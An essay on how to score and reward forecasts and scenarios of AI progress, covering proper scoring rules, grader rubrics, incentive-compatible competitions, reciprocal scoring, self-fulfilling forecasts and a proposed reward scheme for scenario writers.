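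In general, no scoring rule can identify the better-informed side if one side speaks after the other. Decisions to accept or reject a risky project, which resemble a regulator's decision to approve an AI model, are an exception. In these cases, a score can identify the better-informed side if the adviser speaks first, but not if the regulator does. Critics of a regulator should therefore publish their recommendation on each model before the decision, because this kind of score can't show whether later criticism is correct.

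### Claims that people have to judge

Some claims can't be settled with a number. METR's survey defined equal performance between models by how a hypothetical panel of experts would compare their economic value, so someone has to appoint a real panel before anyone can score those forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel would consider the best overall match in 2030. Their rapid scenario includes AI researchers that finish years of work in months or days and robots that can help in any home or factory. If the AI researchers exist by then but the robots don't, sensible panel members could disagree about which scenario came true.

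A rubric written alongside the forecast should settle such cases. It can list the domains, give each a threshold and a weight, and include a rule for missing evidence. Graders can practise applying it to past years. If they disagree about whether AI met a threshold in 2025, the wording needs revising before anyone forecasts with it.

Using several graders reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If five graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If they all rely on the same company's announcement, they will make the same mistake and be little better than one grader. Graders should work separately, without knowing who made which forecast, and record their verdicts before discussing them.

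Forecasters shouldn't influence the verdicts on their own claims. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, analyses paid advisers whose reports may rightly affect a decision but may also sway whoever grades them. He proved that honest advice pays if:

advantage of honesty > stake in the decision + 2 × L × ε

L measures how much the verdict can change the adviser's pay, and ε is the most her report can shift the probability of a verdict. Suppose L is 100 points, her report can shift that probability by three percentage points, and getting her preferred decision is worth five points to her. Honesty then has to be worth more than 11 points. Larger payments can outweigh her stake in the decision, but they also raise L, so they don't reduce the problem of a swayed grader. The organizer has to lower ε instead, for example with hidden tests, later audits or evidence from other people's reports.

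The writer of an AI scenario can therefore help draft the rubric beforehand but shouldn't choose the graders or supply their summary of the evidence. Using AI graders doesn't remove the risk. Della Penna cites evidence that language models used as judges favour text they recognize as their own, so an AI grader may favour a forecast written with the same model.

The organizer also has to say in advance how a split vote counts. Suppose three of five graders decide that a claim came true, and that one forecaster gave it 90% and another gave it 60%.

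| Rule | Log score for 90% | Log score for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| Average of the scores under each grader's verdict | −0.98 | −0.67 |

Each rule produces a different winner. Both are proper, but one scores the probability that a majority of graders will say yes, and the other scores the expected share who will. A forecaster could honestly put the first at 90% and the second at 60%, so she needs to know the rule before she writes down a number.

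## Rewarding honest scenario work before the outcome is known

Someone who publishes a takeoff scenario today may wait ten years for a final score. Meanwhile, she can gain readers, prizes, grants and influence. A proper scoring rule makes honesty her best choice only if she wants the highest expected score. If she wants to rank first, attract an audience or change a policy, she may do better by publishing something she doesn't believe.

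### Prizes for the top scorer

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two forecasters competing for a prize for the better score. One thinks an event has an 80% chance, and the other thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning is 80%.

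The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. In a contest between AI scenarios, a writer whose honest median is 2032 could similarly bet everything on a year nobody else had chosen.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best choice if the reports and results alone determine the winner. They suggest a lottery instead:

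chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here n is the number of forecasters, and each score is between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared error. The next table applies the formula to the first forecaster, assuming her rival reports 90%.

| She reports | Her chance if the event happens | Her chance if it doesn't | Overall, by her own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
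| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

She now does slightly better by being honest. With a prize of $10,000, exaggerating lowers her expected winnings by about $110. Luck still matters a lot, because no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants. In a contest with ten entrants, a perfect forecaster would have at most a one-in-five chance of winning.

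A second version runs one lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster. But honest forecasts are guaranteed to give forecasters their best chance of winning only if they believe the result of one question gives no information about the others. AI milestones don't meet this condition, because faster progress would bring many of them forward together.

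Neither version can use the log score, because it has no lower limit. The CRPS works if the organizer fixes the last deadline and rescales the scores. A funder could also avoid the problem by paying every entrant according to her score, though small payments to everyone attract less publicity than one large prize.

### Easy claims, vague claims and vivid stories

Scoring rules measure the accuracy of a writer's probabilities, but she usually chooses which claims to publish. If she publishes only claims that she correctly thinks are 95% likely, she can expect a Brier score of about 0.05. An equally good forecaster who publishes claims that she correctly thinks are 60% likely can expect 0.24, which looks much worse. The remedy is to have outsiders give their own probabilities for the same claims on the day of publication, and to reward the writer for scoring better than they do.

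Vague wording also lets writers avoid being proved wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, notes that most existing long-term forecasts were too imprecise to evaluate rigorously. A writer who leaves her thresholds open can claim success later. Unless scoring rewards clarity in its own right, this puts writers who state their thresholds, and so can visibly fail, at a disadvantage.

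Scenarios can get attention within days, whether or not they are accurate. Vivid ones tend to get the most, and their details also make them seem more likely than they are. Kokotajlo and colleagues said of Scott Alexander's contribution to *AI 2027* that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Making a forecast readable isn't dishonest, but a scenario in which AI progress slowly levels off would struggle to get the same audience, however accurate it was. A funder should therefore pay for the parts that readers tend to skip, such as probabilities and the results that would refute the scenario.

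### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Some claims need to be rewarded before the outcome is known because nobody could collect the reward if they came true. A forecaster who is paid afterwards does best to give the bioweapon attack in *AI 2027* a probability of zero, since she can collect only if it doesn't happen. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same problem with an employee asked to estimate the chance that her firm will go bankrupt.

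Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth, her best guess about their median is her best guess about the truth. The method can also score forecasts on questions that no event will settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented.

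But honesty isn't the only stable outcome. If everyone expects everyone else to write down zero without thinking, writing down zero earns the full prize. Karger and colleagues show that careful work becomes the only stable outcome if the forecasters know that at least one of them will always work hard, and if they expect careful people to reach the same answer. Their other precautions include keeping teams anonymous, to prevent collusion, and making them large, so that it's less likely that only one team has useful information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

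In their main test, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. The team offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardized error scale, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a measure that used their full ranges.

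This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting proven experts, whom the organizers were scoring against real events, rather than two similar groups predicting each other. Four-week forecasts of oil prices also show little about decade-long forecasts of AI.

Two older methods ask less of the respondents' forecasting skill and more of the organizer's assumptions. Peer prediction pays a person according to how well her report predicts somebody else's, and in its original form the organizer has to know what everyone believed beforehand. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for her own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. The reward for an answer is:

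ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that people predicted)

Suppose 30% of an AI company's researchers say that AI could replace their team, and everyone had predicted that 15% would. Those who said yes score ln 2, or 0.69, and those who said no score ln(70 ÷ 85), or −0.19. People who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than others do, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

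The proof requires many respondents with the same starting beliefs, but real respondents' beliefs often differ widely. Respondents can also earn more by colluding. In one online experiment, players who could repeat a simple peer-prediction game soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful. That game made cheating unusually easy, but AI scenario writers know each other and talk often, which could also help them collude.

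In most tests of the truth serum, people were told only that honesty would maximize their reward, not how the scoring worked. In one test, 81% of students said they would vote for a donation when the vote was hypothetical, but 40% voted for it when the money was real. When students in the hypothetical vote were told that honesty would maximize their reward, the figure was 66%. This shows that people respond to being told so, whether or not there is a working formula. After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann concluded that the evidence doesn't yet justify using them in science, policy or business.

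### When everyone makes the same mistake

All of these methods can reward an error that forecasters share, and AI forecasts have contained several. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and domain experts gave it 8.6%.

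Suppose a participant had believed the probability was 30%. A reciprocal score based on the superforecasters' 2.3% would have given her a squared error of 0.08 for reporting her belief and zero for copying theirs. Against the real outcome, her forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and theirs gets 0.95, where lower is better, so reciprocal scoring would have rewarded her for replacing her forecast with a less accurate one.

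The tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who did it worst put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who understood the opposing arguments best were less worried. But people with typical views may find it easier to guess what others think, and that isn't evidence that their views are right.

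Replacing people with AI forecasters doesn't solve this yet. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it did.

Near-term indicators give forecasters feedback from real events. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends choosing groups of indicators closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other. It also recommends pairing each distant question with a reciprocal one, to give forecasters feedback within days.

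People who forecast the near term well aren't necessarily the ones to trust about the long run. Once 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on them and their beliefs about existential risk. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "continue the trend". Many of the questions were about nuclear weapons or renewable energy and had little to do with AI. For a takeoff scenario, an early sign is worth rewarding only if a rival scenario predicts something different.

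### Warnings that change the outcome

Kokotajlo and colleagues hope that *AI 2027* will start a conversation about how to steer towards good futures. If governments read it and prevent its "race" ending, the forecast will be wrong because they heeded the warning. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that it would be "poor form to celebrate anticipating an avertable train-wreck".

A forecast can also make its own prediction more likely. Suppose the chance of an all-out AI race between the United States and China is 30% plus 0.6 times whatever probability a famous forecaster publishes. If she publishes 75%, the chance becomes 75%, so her forecast is accurate and her expected Brier score is 0.19. If she exaggerates and publishes 100%, her expected score improves to 0.10, but the chance of a race rises to 90%, which makes the world more dangerous.

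*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructed alternatives that avoid it in a model with yes-or-no outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that if a forecaster's influence is limited, some rules can make the report with the highest expected score on a yes-or-no question as close to accurate as desired. It also proved that no rule can do this with more than two outcomes, so the guarantee can't be extended to a forecast spread over many possible years.

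Sometimes no accurate forecast exists because the forecast itself changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a COVID-19 wave exceeds 50%. In this example, a wave always comes without distancing and never comes with it. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to no wave and any other forecast leads to one, so no single forecast is accurate. The forecaster can instead give two forecasts, a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it, which are both accurate whatever the government does.

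A scenario writer can do the same, as in this invented example:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments impose a slowdown | 30% |
| AI takeover by 2035 if they don't | 40% |
| AI takeover by 2035 if they do | 5% |

Together these imply a 29.5% chance of a takeover. If governments impose the slowdown and no takeover follows, the scorer uses the first and third forecasts. The 40% forecast stays unscored, so the good outcome doesn't count as proof that the writer's warning was right or that it was a false alarm.

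This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response she names, and if nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. The first condition could fail if the scenario also leads companies to change their safety practices, and the second if governments act only after an accident has shown that AI is dangerous. The writer should list in advance the laws or agreements that would count as a response. Otherwise she could excuse a failed forecast by saying the warning worked, as easily as by saying she was right but too early.

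Even with paired forecasts, a writer can gain by steering the decision, as the expert on solar and wind power could. Boeken and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to combine a proper score with a payment based on how well the decision turns out, but few governments could agree on such a payment for AI policy.

### Bounties, scorecards and panels

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes to the best alternative scenarios. Prizes like these pay writers before the outcome is known and encourage disagreement, but judges have to decide which scenario is best. Entrants may write to please them, especially if the judges wrote the original. The team's $500 payments for finding errors in its timelines model are easier to defend, because anyone can check whether an error is real.

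The annual State of AI Report has a longer public record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions.

Its rules are stricter than most. The authors never edit the original wording, publish a reason for each verdict, and count a late event as a miss. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked this prediction wrong in 2019 and kept that verdict when chips became central to export controls in 2022.

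But the authors grade themselves, and the score depends heavily on how they treat partial successes. Their 2025 predictions include two hits, five partials and three misses, which gives 20% if partials count for nothing and 45% if they count as half. They also prefer bold predictions, which they consider more informative, so their score shouldn't be compared with a coin toss. Without a probability for each claim, from them or from outsiders, nobody can tell whether 48% is impressive.

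*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys that collect probabilities from 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. The fourth survey asked about AI's effect on AI research, which is central to the *AI 2027* scenario.

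In one LEAP question, experts forecast whether the average panelist in 2030 will say that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. They gave rapid progress an average probability of 23% and slow progress 28%. The panelists will have seen the events by then, so they will be better judges than a group today predicting another group's answers. But many of them will also have made forecasts on the question they are grading.

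LEAP's experts can share errors too. Their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030, a level that AI passed in 2026. So the panel is more useful as a baseline than as a target. A writer who publishes her own probabilities for LEAP's questions can earn credit for being right where the panel was wrong, but she would lose money for the same disagreement if a funder paid her to match the panel.

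### Should exploratory scenarios be scored at all?

Scenario planners object that scoring misses the purpose of their work. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argues that neither experts nor forecasters reliably predict how AI will develop, so governments should test their strategies against several plausible futures. Rewarding accuracy could instead push every writer towards the same likely future. Penalising writers for including an unlikely but dangerous future would also make scenario sets like the Centre for Future Generations' less useful to policymakers.

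That is a good reason not to score such scenarios on their events. But Convergence Analysis itself accepts that most strategies work in some scenarios and not in others, so planners have to decide which are more likely. Suppose a licensing law would do 10 units of good if AI takes off quickly and 5 units of harm if progress levels off. The law is worth passing only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above one in three. A government can't work out whether it is from a set of scenarios without probabilities.

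Exploratory scenarios also contain causal claims. For example, a writer might claim that a treaty would slow development by two years, which an evaluator can score if governments sign the treaty. Writers who leave out dates and overall probabilities get no marks for timing, but they can still compete on causal claims and clarity.

### A reward scheme

A funder could give four separate marks, some of them long before the outcome.

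| Mark | What earns it | When | Who awards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Readers agree on how to judge the claims | At publication | Readers who don't know the writer |
| Links | Good conditional forecasts, tested first on early signs | As each condition occurs | Evaluators with access to the necessary data |
| Schedule | Dates that beat a baseline | On fixed dates each year | An outside scorekeeper |
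| Revision | New forecasts that beat the ones they replace | On the same dates | The same scorekeeper |

To test a claim's clarity, the organizer can write ten imaginary outcomes and ask five readers, working separately, whether each outcome would make the claim true. If all five agree on eight of the outcomes, the writer gets a clarity score of 80%. She can reword the claim to resolve the other two before publication.

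Links are hard to measure because the evidence is often inside AI companies. A funder who can check only some of them should choose those at random after the writers have published. Lehmann notes that a proper score still encourages honest forecasts as long as there is some chance that someone will check the answer. A link could also earn early credit if reading it improves people's forecasts of the near-term signs. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a precedent, since the Forecasting Research Institute designed it to encourage arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

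Revision deserves a mark because Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect the most useful forecasters to be people who update well over short periods, not long-range visionaries. Regular surveys of the same people, like LEAP's, may help to identify them, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But paying for improvement alone would encourage writers to start with a bad forecast. Giving the first forecast and the improvement equal weight doesn't fix this:

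first score + (revised score − first score) = revised score

If a writer's total is the score of her first forecast plus the change in score after she revises it, the first score cancels out and she could put anything in that forecast. If the first score counts twice, the total is the first score plus the revised one, and she has a reason to be honest both times. For cash payments, the scorekeeper should use a score with a lower limit, such as the Brier score, and pay everyone according to their scores instead of giving one prize to the leader.

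Scenario writers shouldn't award any of the marks, even if they have graded themselves strictly before. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (Rogers, 2022) proposes replacing central referees with a crowd that writes the questions and judges the results, subject to checks and balances. This would reduce the power of any one grader, but takeoff forecasting is a small field, so the crowd might be mostly the writers' friends and rivals. Paid outsiders are a safer choice. Funders often have views on AI policy, so they should commit the money before anyone submits a scenario and have no vote on the marks.
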